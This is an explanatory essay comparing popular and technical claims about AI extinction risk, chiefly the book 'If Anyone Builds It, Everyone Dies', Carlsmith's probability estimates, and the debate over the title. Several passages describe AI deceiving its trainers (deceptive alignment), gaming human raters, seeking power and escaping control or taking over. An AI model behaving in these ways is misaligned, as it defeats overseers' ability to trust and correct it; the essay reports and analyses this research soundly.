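# Popular and technical statements of AI risk, and which of them should be scored

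## What do the popular and the technical texts each claim?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill every human being or irreversibly take control of humanity's future. Developers train modern AI models instead of programming their behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure, and the developers only partly know what the network has learned. It may have learned goals that differ from the ones they intended, which researchers call misalignment. Misalignment may do little harm in a weak system. The fear is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, because people might be unable to stop such a system once it was pursuing the wrong goal.

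Writers on AI risk tend to write differently for the general public than for specialists. Their popular warnings are mostly short and confident, while their technical ones usually come with conditions and hedges, which are words or numbers that weaken a claim or mark doubt ("probably", "10%"). This difference can affect scoring, which means comparing what a text claimed with later evidence and giving it credit or blame. A judge who scores the popular version may reach a different verdict from one who scores the technical version, and either judge first has to work out what the author committed to.

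The best-known popular warnings come from two people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it and has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want. Nate Soares is MIRI's president and previously worked at Microsoft and Google.

### The TIME article

In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an article for TIME, that he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

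Yudkowsky's main claim is that if somebody builds an AI of superhuman intelligence "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", "the most likely result" is that everyone on Earth will die. He adds that many researchers share this expectation. This claim has a condition (the current circumstances), a strength (most likely) and an outcome (everyone dead). He then strengthens the claim by explaining that "most likely" means "the obvious thing that would happen", not some remote chance. He concedes that people could in principle survive building something much smarter than themselves, but says this would take precision, preparation, new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI from today's.

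Yudkowsky's wording gets stronger as the article goes on. A few paragraphs later he still qualifies the claim with "under present conditions" and "I expect", and the dead include all biological life. Further down he writes, "If we actually do this, we are all going to die", and in the closing lines, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". By then the hedge is gone and the only condition left is going ahead on "this". A reader of the whole article can infer the rest of the condition, because the sentences just before are about how unready people are. But the first and last versions are worded differently, and either can be quoted accurately as Yudkowsky's claim.

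"Most likely" is also less definite than it looks. Strictly, it means more likely than any other single outcome, which could be true at 40% if there were many other possibilities. His phrase "the obvious thing" suggests he had a much higher probability in mind, but he gives no number. He also gives no date, and warns that nobody can calculate in advance "what happens when". On timing, he says only that the deaths follow shortly after somebody builds a too-powerful AI.

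Yudkowsky supports the claim with a few paragraphs of argument and cites no experiments. He expects that, without insights nobody yet has, an AI would not do what people want, would be indifferent to them, and could use their bodies as raw material. It would not stay inside computers, he argues, because anyone can already email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. He also argues that people would not get a second try, because engineers ordinarily learn to make something safe by failing and fixing it, and here the first failure would kill them. He thinks making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take thirty years or more. To describe a conflict between people and such an AI, he uses analogies, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program. He proposes an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, which governments would enforce by airstrike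 if necessary.

### The book and its thesis sentence

Two and a half years later, Little, Brown published the book-length case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). The title is the short claim, which omits the conditions. Inside, Yudkowsky and Soares state the conditional claim that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if any company or group in the world builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

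The condition about techniques covers how developers build AI, by training very large neural networks and adjusting them by feedback, while the condition about understanding covers what they know about the result. One could change without the other. If researchers learned to read a network's goals directly from its numbers, while companies went on training networks in the same way, the first condition would still hold but the second would not, and the thesis sentence would make no prediction about that case. However, the words "anything remotely like" broaden both conditions to include a good deal of ordinary progress, so a modestly improved training method would still meet the first condition. The sentence does not specify how much improvement would be enough to fall outside either condition.

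The book's thesis states the outcome with an unhedged "will", whereas the TIME article had "most likely" near the top. The authors write, "We do not mean that as hyperbole," and add that they are not exaggerating for effect. Their next sentence is a little softer, because it says they think this is "the most direct extrapolation" from today's knowledge, evidence and institutional conduct. That presents the certainty as their own judgment about where present conditions lead.

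Their prediction that humanity will die out is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. They say the situation "is not hopeless", because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent it. Someone could accept the whole thesis and still put the chance of extinction at 5% if they were confident that governments would step in. People who call the book a prophecy of doom tend to miss this condition.

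The short claim also appears outside the book's cover. On the book's website, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares writes for both authors that companies are racing to build superintelligence and that "If they get there, everyone dies." He states no condition about techniques or understanding nearby. The American edition of Yudkowsky and Soares has the subtitle "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", while the British subtitle, "The Case Against Superintelligent AI", is not a prediction. A sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong adds the missing conditions to the title in square brackets, and the reviewer says he would put "probably" before "dies". People disagree about whether the title is a shortened form of the thesis or a separate claim.

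In September 2026 Soares restated his position in an essay for the news site Zeteo. If anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, Soares wrote, "the most likely outcome" is that everyone on Earth will die. This version includes the condition about techniques but not the one about understanding, and its claim is again as strong as the 2023 article's. The change may not be a retreat from the book's "will", since the TIME article had both wordings within a couple of pages and the two authors may treat them as interchangeable. The difference matters for scoring, because a world in which somebody builds superintelligence and people survive would contradict "will die" but only count against "most likely".

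The same essay describes "a slightly weaker version" of the view as mainstream among AI researchers. In this version, rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction. The difference is larger than "slightly" suggests. If "the most likely outcome" means anything above even odds, the weaker version lowers the threshold from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1 to 9. The two versions may have much the same policy implications, since few people would board an aeroplane with either chance of crashing. But a person can accept the 10% version and still think that Soares is probably wrong.

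### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to estimate the risk step by step, though it predates the current generation of AI. It breaks the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each one a probability. Yudkowsky and Soares both commented on early stages of the work.

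The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world, and that model is accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since an APS system need not outperform people at everything.

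Each probability in the report assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities is valid. The chance that all six premises are true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
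| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
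| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This gives the report's headline figure of about 5%. Carlsmith gave some premises lower probabilities because he saw several things that might save people. On premise 2, companies might get most of what they want from collections of narrow, specialised systems that never plan as a single agent. On premise 3, he expected it to be very hard to build a system with no tendency at all to seek power, but he was much less sure it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet. He thought ordinary testing should catch many problems, and that a system would need a fairly specific set of incentives to hide its goals during testing. On premise 4, he expected smaller accidents to come first and give warning. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas,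 is far short of the end of human control.

Carlsmith's catastrophe differs from the one in the TIME article and the book. It is the permanent, unintended loss of power by nearly all humans. He lists extinction as one way this could happen, but people might also live on under systems they no longer control. So even the 5% includes outcomes in which people survive, and the chance that everyone dies in this kind of scenario must be equal or lower.

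The figure also includes the possibility that nobody builds such systems, which the book's thesis sets aside by starting with "if". Leaving out the first two premises and multiplying the other four gives a number closer to the book's question, 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. The book's thesis would require each of those four premises to be close to 100%. The match is loose, because the book is about superintelligence, and Carlsmith says his numbers would rise for sufficiently advanced systems. Still, the comparison helps locate the disagreement, which is mostly about how hard it is to build a safe system and whether people could contain an unsafe one, and very little about whether such AI is possible.

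Carlsmith warned that the number should be "held very lightly". His low and high estimates for the premises gave answers of about 1% and about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He noted that the people he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it. He also discussed the "multiple stage fallacy", an objection he credits to Yudkowsky. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps lowers the product whatever the truth is. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%. To check his result, Carlsmith redid the calculation with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being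 true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that.

In May 2022, a little over a year after making the report public, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note includes no new figures for the separate premises. The new estimate is at least double the first and well inside the range he originally published.

### Two papers without a number

Much of the technical literature gives no probability. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which MIRI supported, examines how a trained system could end up with a goal of its own. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on some objective represented inside it. A training procedure is an optimizer because it searches for good settings of the network. The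 network it finds may also be an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective may differ from the one that training scored it on.

In the paper's toy example, a program learns to get through mazes. It is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door is red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards during training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the program may competently head for the red objects. The paper also draws an analogy to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced humans, who want other things and may choose to have no children. It says this analogy probably won't survive intense scrutiny.

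*Risks from Learned Optimization* makes modest claims about the real world. It says that some machine learning systems might turn out to be mesa-optimizers, that the conditions that produce them are "very poorly understood", and that it might be possible to prevent them altogether. Its two main points are questions about when trained systems will be optimizers and what their objectives will be. It forecasts almost nothing, but it describes a mechanism that the popular texts rely on but mostly assert without explaining.

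In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) tied the worry to the training methods then in use. They assume that developers make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental work, by training a large network on text and other data and then adjusting it according to human ratings of its behaviour. They argue that such a system would learn to earn high ratings by exploiting the raters' mistakes, and would acquire unintended goals that carry over to new situations. They argue that it would also seek power, because money, influence and continued operation help with almost any goal.

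The argument depends most on what happens during training. Suppose a system already has a misaligned long-term goal and can represent that it is in training. Good behaviour then serves that goal, because it makes people more likely to trust the system and deploy it widely. It also makes training less likely to alter the goal, since training reinforces whatever produced the well-rated behaviour. So the system behaves well until doing so no longer serves its goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and if it occurs, good test results do not show that a system is safe.

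The paper supports parts of this argument with experiments. In one, researchers used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. In a test added in a revision, GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of questions about its own nature and training. These results bear on the early steps of the argument. The later steps remain conjecture, as the paper acknowledges in a section on "pre-formal conjectures". That section urges caution about phenomena that nobody has yet cleanly observed, but argues that waiting for clean observations could mean waiting too long.

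"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" also hedges inconsistently. In the abstract, AGIs "could" learn goals that conflict with human interests, "without substantial effort to prevent it". In the introduction, systems trained in the way the paper describes "will likely" learn to plan towards such goals, and in the conclusion they "may". These verbs differ less than "most likely" and "will" in the TIME article, but a specialist reader still has to decide which one to treat as the paper's claim. The paper bluntly calls deploying power-seeking AGI an unacceptable risk, even if nobody can say how it would gain power.

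### Audience and confidence

The confident texts so far have been the public ones, but Yudkowsky's technical writing is strong evidence that writers don't put on that confidence for the public. Yudkowsky (2022), *AGI Ruin*, is a long LessWrong post written for people who already knew the field. Near the start, he assumes that readers are familiar with the basics, and a writer who shares his worry later posted a simpler list, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, because the original dwells on specific open technical problems. Yet Yudkowsky introduces *AGI Ruin* as a list of "reasons why AGI will kill you", which is just as confident as his TIME article nine months later. He also uses the same standard of safety in both. According to a *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, "lethally difficult" does not refer to making a perfect AI, and in TIME he means by safety only "not killing literally everyone".

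Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 paper and now head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, provides an example of the reverse. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on the social network X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported some 40 million views of that reply within two days. The reply was a statement to the general public, and it was hedged and gave a probability and a time limit, neither of which the 2019 paper gives. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported that Hubinger also said current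 models were not an extinction threat, and that Coxon told CNN the same.

People in the industry call a figure like Hubinger's a "p(doom)". Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* explains the term as the chance a person gives to advanced AI one day causing a disaster that threatens humanity's survival, and notes that estimates differ enormously. Numbers have a clear advantage over words like "could", which is true of anything with a probability above zero. They let others ask whether a person is well calibrated, meaning that claims they make at 80% confidence come true 80% of the time.

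For Yudkowsky and Hubinger, the level of confidence seems to depend more on the writer than on the audience. These are only two people, and Hubinger's view may well have changed in the seven years between his texts. But the MIRI authors describe their own practice in the same way. On the book's website, Soares argues that watering down the message would be dishonest, that listeners notice when someone pushes a worry they hold to be secondary, and that "carefully couched" arguments have run their course. Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows the field closely, contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists" in his *Book Review* of the MIRI book. The incrementalists prefer a moderate tone that preserves relations with universities, industry and government. He writes that each camp honestly holds its position and also happens to think its own way of talking is better public relations.

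Coxon's thread claims that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, audience does affect confidence, but in the opposite direction from the one critics of the book suspect, because the public hears less alarm than insiders feel. Three years earlier, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that more researchers dared to predict catastrophe in private than in public. The evidence for both claims is testimony. Several current and former employees of the big laboratories backed Coxon on what researchers believe, which is easier to confirm than whether they soften it in public. None of the replies that Zeteo collected compares an executive's private words with the public ones, so the claim of softening rests mainly on Coxon.

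In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, quotes both posts and accepts that Coxon is in a position to report what people at those companies think. He doubts that their technical skill tells them much about how the world beyond their field works, or about how a war between people and machines would go, and he finds the book's account of how extinction would happen unconvincing. The posts are good evidence of what people inside the laboratories believe, but weaker evidence about extinction. Marcus also makes an unhedged popular claim in his headline. He denies that AI is going to kill everyone by 2030, whereas Coxon had reported a belief that it could.

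### The texts side by side

For each text, the table lists the conditions, the strength of the wording, the outcome, any date, and the method.

| Text | Audience | Conditions | Strength | Outcome | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, TIME, 2023 | Public | Circumstances remotely like the current ones; only "this" by the end | "Most likely", then "will" | Everyone dies | None | Argument and analogy |
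| Yudkowsky and Soares, title, 2025 | Public | Somebody builds it | "Dies" | Everyone dies | None | Left to the book |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, thesis sentence, 2025 | Public | Techniques and understanding remotely like today's | "Will" | Everyone dies | None | Extrapolation from present knowledge and conduct |
| Soares, Zeteo essay, 2026 | Public | Techniques remotely like today's | "Most likely" | Everyone dies | None | Statement of a view |
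| Hubinger's post, 2026 | Public | None | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Personal estimate |
| Coxon's post, 2026 | Public | None | "Could" | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | Report of colleagues' beliefs |
| *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | Specialists | Somebody builds AGI | "Will" | AGI kills people | None | List of arguments |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Specialists | None on the total; each premise assumes the earlier ones | About 5%, later over 10% | Humanity permanently loses power | By 2070 | Product of six estimates |
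| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Specialists | Training produces an optimizer with a different objective | "Might", "could" | A system competently pursues the wrong goal | None | Definitions and conceptual analysis |
| Ngo and colleagues, 2022 | Specialists | AGI from the training methods of the time, without substantial effort at prevention | "Could" to "will likely" | People irreversibly lose control | None; AGI in "years or decades" | Argument tied to experiments |

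Some rows that look opposed are compatible. Hubinger's 10% is not conditional on anyone building superintelligence, so it already includes the chance that nobody does in the next ten years. Leaving aside deaths from weaker systems, it is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence in that time, multiplied by the chance that, if so, everyone dies before the ten years are up. One person might put the first at 12% and the second at 95%, which gives a little over 11%. Another might say 80% and 15%, which gives 12%. Both could agree with Hubinger's sentence, even though the first person agrees with the book almost completely and the second thinks its central claim is probably false.

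The "at least 10%" in Soares's essay is a different quantity because it is conditional. It is the chance of extinction if people rush to build superintelligence. Both the first person and the second, at 15%, would accept it. Carlsmith's "over 10%" is a third quantity, with a deadline of 2070 and an outcome that people might survive. In September 2026, a newspaper reader could have seen all three described as "a 10% chance of doom".

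## Is the short claim a simplification or a different claim?

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits the thesis sentence's two conditions, about current techniques and present understanding. If those conditions no longer hold when someone builds superintelligence, the short claim still implies that everyone dies, but the thesis sentence does not apply. The short claim is therefore logically stronger, and a person can believe the thesis sentence without believing the short claim. Inferring the short claim from the thesis sentence requires a further premise, and specialists who argue about the title disagree mostly about that premise.

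### The missing premise

Buck Shlegeris, who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that might be misaligned. In his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (Shlegeris, 2025), he rejects the book's thesis but recommends the book to lay readers and calls its first two parts the best introduction to misalignment available to them. He is "quite sympathetic" to something like the conditional claim. His main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares often state the conditional claim but also frequently state or imply the short one.

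Shlegeris sees two ways to argue from the conditional claim to the short one. One is to add that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, either because it comes very soon or because weaker AI changes little before then. He used to argue this way and thought the authors did too. He now doubts that they do, because they don't predict when superintelligence will arrive and don't want to argue that weaker AI will be unimportant.

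He therefore attributes a different argument to them, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. But somebody might build it in a very different world. It could be decades away, people might have had powerful AI for some time by then, and researchers might have much more practice at getting AI systems to do what they want.
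3. Those differences will not change the outcome.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies.

Step 3 is the extra premise. Shlegeris calls it "tricky hypothesis 2" and says the book contains almost nothing about step 2 or step 3. He thinks step 3 is false. He expects that before superintelligence arrives, researchers will have worked with much stronger AI than today's and seen it do unintended things with noticeably bad results. He thinks this period will offer many chances to reduce the risk. He would accept a weaker claim, that it is unclear whether people will survive and that none of the reasons for hope is airtight. Many of those reasons, he says, depend on every company with dangerous models taking competent precautions. He later commented that the wrong thesis was a bigger problem than he had first thought, partly because he has to attach a disclaimer whenever he recommends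 the book.

The journalist Kelsey Piper found a related gap. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), her review for the magazine The Argument, lists two premises that she says run through the whole book with barely any argument. The first is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that lacks long-term goals of its own. The second is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. This premise overlaps with step 3, because waiting is more attractive if people will learn something useful by doing so. Piper says she wishes the authors had defended both premises, though she does not say that either is false.

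They do defend step 3 outside the book. On the book's website, they repeat the TIME article's argument that nobody would get a second try when they answer whether people will muddle through as usual. Yudkowsky made the point again in a May 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). His opening example is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade seriously. Engineers on Earth could still update its software, but an update they sent in 1982 overwrote the data it used to point its antenna, and they lost contact for good.

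All of this is compatible with researchers learning something before superintelligence arrives. A commenter on Shlegeris's review describes Yudkowsky's position as the claim that they can't learn *enough* before the first attempt that matters. A comment on the *Irretrievability* essay makes a similar point with an analogy. If Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, Bob doesn't answer her by saying that she underrates the importance of revenue. He has to compare the revenue with the rent.

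Shlegeris disagrees with the book on that comparison. Another commenter on the review, who had read or skimmed nearly every AI safety paper of 2024, agrees with the book that alignment research today resembles alchemy. As this commenter reads him, Shlegeris hopes that AI assistance will take the field from alchemy to a first-attempt moon landing in about three years, a hope the commenter calls "only moderately crazy". A third commenter suggests that the years before superintelligence may make things worse, because the money flowing into AI will make it harder to stop. If so, the differences would matter and step 3 would be false as worded, but the conclusion could still be true, because the argument only requires that the differences not lower the risk much.

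### The motte-and-bailey charge

Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood, raised a sharper version of the objection in a comment on *The title is reasonable* (2025), in which Raemon, who helps to run LessWrong, defends the book. Greenblatt said the defence felt like a motte-and-bailey, where someone advances a strong claim and retreats to a weaker one when challenged.

Greenblatt distinguishes the motte, that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence directly by scaling up something like current methods with no better understanding, from the bailey, that on the current path superintelligence will kill everyone unless there is a miracle or a long pause (for example, more than 15 years). He thinks the motte doesn't establish the bailey, because companies will probably have huge amounts of work from weaker AI systems before anyone builds superintelligence. By then, both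 the methods and the understanding would differ from today's. He says the new methods might be no safer, but the motte no longer describes what is likely to happen.

Greenblatt's charge is mainly against Raemon's defence. He says Yudkowsky and Soares "clearly intend to make a pretty broad claim", and that Raemon made it look narrow. He reads their words "anything remotely like current techniques" as covering a future in which companies hand AI research over to AI systems built in roughly today's way, which then design their successors. He expects something like that by default and thinks it would probably go well if those earlier systems were well aligned. He calls this his main disagreement with the book.

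Another commenter, Vaniver, asked what was gained by pointing out that methods will change, if current ones seem lethal and later ones might be worse. Ben Pace objected to treating the narrow, conditional claim as a technicality. He wrote that it is important news by itself, because most people have never heard that current methods might produce something lethal. That is a good reason to publish the conditional claim, but it doesn't make the short claim equivalent, and Pace accepted a reply along those lines.

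### Raemon's defence

Raemon separates the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerated from the complaint that they are overconfident. He rejects the first outright, because their years of consistent writing show that they believe their title. This is a strong answer to a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't settle whether the title and the thesis sentence are the same claim, since people can sincerely believe two different things.

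Raemon also argues that the text states the conditions, and that many critics who think they disagree with the thesis do not. A critic may expect researchers to become able to predict how the next AI system will behave, or expect developers to move from systems that they "grow" by opaque training to systems that they understand. Neither expectation contradicts the thesis sentence, because in both cases its conditions would no longer hold. But a critic with either expectation may well think the title is false. If developers came to understand their systems, built superintelligence and everyone lived, that would refute the title but not the thesis sentence. Raemon's defence of the thesis relies on the conditions that the title leaves out, so it also shows how much the two claims can differ.

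Raemon conceded to Greenblatt that his phrasing had been "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish", though less than Greenblatt alleged. He now said that "anything like current understanding" sets a very high bar, and that progress in reading networks at the current rate would fairly clearly not meet it. He agreed that people could reasonably disagree about how large a change would be enough.

Raemon himself puts about 60% on "if anyone built It, everyone would die" and about 80% on the result being "unrecoverably catastrophic". He attributes the other 20% to a mix of luck and the possibility that his whole picture is mistaken. So although his post is called "The title is reasonable", he thinks there is about a 40% chance that the title is false. He sees no contradiction, and compares a hypothetical 1950s book called "Nuclear War would kill us all". He thinks its claim would have been wrong, because nuclear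 war would probably leave survivors, but not unreasonable to argue. By "reasonable" he means that someone with the authors' evidence could responsibly make the claim, which is a lower standard than truth.

### The number in dispute

Invented numbers make it easier to see what the extra premise does. Assume that somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the book's conditions still hold at that point, and that if they do, everyone dies with probability 0.95. Suppose that if they no longer hold, everyone dies with probability 0.3. The probability of the short claim is then

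0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69.

Now change only the 0.3, to 0.9:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.57 + 0.36 = 0.93.

The two people who did these sums agree about the conditional claim and about how likely its conditions are to last. They disagree only about the chance that everyone dies if the world has changed. Step 3 of Shlegeris's reconstruction is equivalent to claiming that this chance is nearly as high as 0.95. Someone who agrees with them on both points but has no view on the disputed number can only put the probability of the short claim between 0.57 and 0.97.

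The sum also shows why the wording of the conditions matters so much. Suppose the 0.4 consists entirely of futures in which AI systems have taken over alignment research. If the phrase "anything remotely like current techniques" covers those futures, as Greenblatt thinks the authors intend, the conditions are certain to hold. The first person's total is still 0.69, which is now also the probability of the conditional claim. The conditional claim is easy to accept when its conditions are read narrowly, but it then differs from the title. Reading them broadly removes that difference and makes the conditional claim as doubtful as the title.

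In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, Greenblatt roughly estimated something close to the disputed number. He imagined a company that spends 5% of its resources on preventing an AI takeover, does not slow down, and hands its safety work to AI systems once they are capable enough. He put the chance of failing to reach a safe handover at about 70% if the company spends the 5% as he would expect, and about 25% if it spends it well. Even after a safe handover, he gave roughly a 20% chance that later systems would escape control. He called the modelling badly oversimplified and later said that one input to the 70% was too pessimistic. He also expected the real situation to be somewhat better, since people would try other plans. These are chances of takeover, not of everyone dying, but they show that a critic of the title can still think the disputed number is alarmingly high.

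### Three tests for a fair simplification

People often leave out qualifications without misleading anyone. The linguist Peter Lasersohn analysed the habit in *Pragmatic Halos* (1999). If Mary arrived fifteen seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is strictly false, but it is close enough for most purposes. An expression's "pragmatic halo" is Lasersohn's term for the near misses that speakers can ignore in a given context. Words such as "exactly" and "all" shrink the halo, so "exactly three o'clock" allows less deviation than "three o'clock", and "all the townspeople are asleep" allows fewer exceptions than "the townspeople are asleep".

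Scientists go further and use statements they know to be false. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin defends such statements when their inaccuracy doesn't interfere with their purpose. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. Angela Potochnik is more permissive in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), arguing that scientists may leave out even important causes if doing so helps them understand the causal pattern they are interested in.

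These accounts suggest asking how much stronger an omission makes a claim, whether a reader can recover what is missing, and whether the missing part would change what the reader does. The gas law does well on all three questions. Its errors are small at ordinary pressures, textbooks explain where they grow, and an engineer working at high pressure can switch to a better equation. "This drug cures the disease" does badly if the drug works only in the first week of illness. The missing condition excludes most patients, readers could not guess it, and a patient who knew about it would hurry to a doctor.

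In terms of strength, whether the title is a simplification or a different claim depends on the disputed number. If that number is 0.9, dropping the conditions lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93, a difference most people would ignore in conversation. If it is 0.3, the probability falls to 0.69. So the title may be loose talk for the authors, like saying "three o'clock", but it is a different claim for Shlegeris.

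On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, the authors write that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A genius doctor might save the friend, but nobody would add that to the warning. The comparison is a good defence of leaving out "almost certainly", but a weaker defence of leaving out the conditions. The friend and the person shouting agree about what poison does and how unlikely the rescue is, whereas specialists do not agree that a good outcome in a changed world would take a miracle.

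Readers can recover the full claim more easily from the title. They can tell that "It" refers to something they need to look up, and the thesis sentence supplies both conditions. They may still miss that the conditions could stop holding before anyone builds superintelligence, a point that Shlegeris says the book hardly discusses. How many people read past a title is a question for experiments on headlines.

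Whether the omission would change what a reader does depends on the decision. For someone deciding whether companies should be racing to build superintelligence, 0.69 and 0.93 are both far too high. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team studying how AI models work internally, made a similar point in reply to Raemon. He took the authors to be defending a probability above 98%, which he thinks is unreasonable, but he finds a figure above 20% highly defensible and high enough to support many of the same conclusions. A commenter on *The Problem*, a MIRI statement of the case against building superintelligence, asked whether a three-year window of work with near-human AI would even "change the take-away".

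The disputed number could matter to someone deciding where to put effort. Suppose a research programme could lower the chance that the book's conditions still hold from 0.6 to 0.5 by improving how well people understand AI. If the disputed number is 0.3, the chance that everyone dies falls from 0.69 to 0.625, or 6.5 percentage points. If it is 0.9, the chance falls from 0.93 to 0.925, or half a point. The programme therefore reduces the risk thirteen times as much under the first estimate as under the second. This fits what people in the dispute recommend. Shlegeris wants most effort to go into opportunities before superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that someone could consistently believe in a 10% chance of ruin and also think that only a global moratorium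 could lower it, though he says he knows of nobody who does.

The title is therefore a fair simplification for readers who already accept step 3 or who only want to know whether to oppose the race. For readers trying to work out how likely extinction is, or what would make it less likely, it is a different claim and needs its own argument.

### "Everyone"

The word "everyone" is a separate problem, because an AI could take control of the world without killing every person. Greenblatt puts the chance of literal extinction, given a takeover, at about 30%. He expects a takeover to kill most people on average, but he thinks that in most takeovers at least some people would still be alive in the ordinary sense. Raemon's figures imply a much higher share. If 80% covers every unrecoverable catastrophe and 60% covers those in which everyone dies, then everyone dies in three quarters of unrecoverable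 catastrophes.

Greenblatt's reason is that sparing people would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. He estimates no more than about a billionth of what it could eventually use, equivalent to a tenth of a penny for someone with a million dollars. Soares replied that an AI would still need a reason to give up even that much, and that nobody knows how to give it one. Raemon granted that the small amount needed is a fine reason to disagree with the literal title.

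Soares also counts more outcomes as death than the word suggests. He would include an AI reshaping people as thoroughly as people turned wolves into dogs, or keeping digital copies of people and selling the copies to aliens. He thinks it is fair to call these outcomes death for a general audience, "especially in a setting with extreme length constraints (like a book title)". He expects that a title with an exception for copies sold to aliens would confuse and frustrate most people, and he is surely right. But Greenblatt answered that the definition makes little difference to their dispute. He is happy to count forced copying and changes that people would find horrifying as death, since the survivors he has in mind are ordinary living humans.

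"Everyone" therefore does poorly on strength, at least if Greenblatt is anywhere near right. The thesis sentence makes this worse, because "everyone, everywhere on Earth", followed by a denial of hyperbole, leaves almost no halo. Recovery is poor too, since few readers would guess that "dies" might include being kept as a pet. The omission does little harm to a reader's decisions, however. Greenblatt himself says the difference between extinction and takeover is not very relevant to decisions, because a takeover would be a disaster either way. His objection is that the overstatement loses the authors support. He says informed readers who notice a weak argument for "everyone" may dismiss the rest, and potential allies have to add a disclaimer before they can endorse the book. Raemon suggested the title "If anyone builds it, everyone loses" but thought it didn't quite work. It would at least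 have avoided this problem.

### The takeover story

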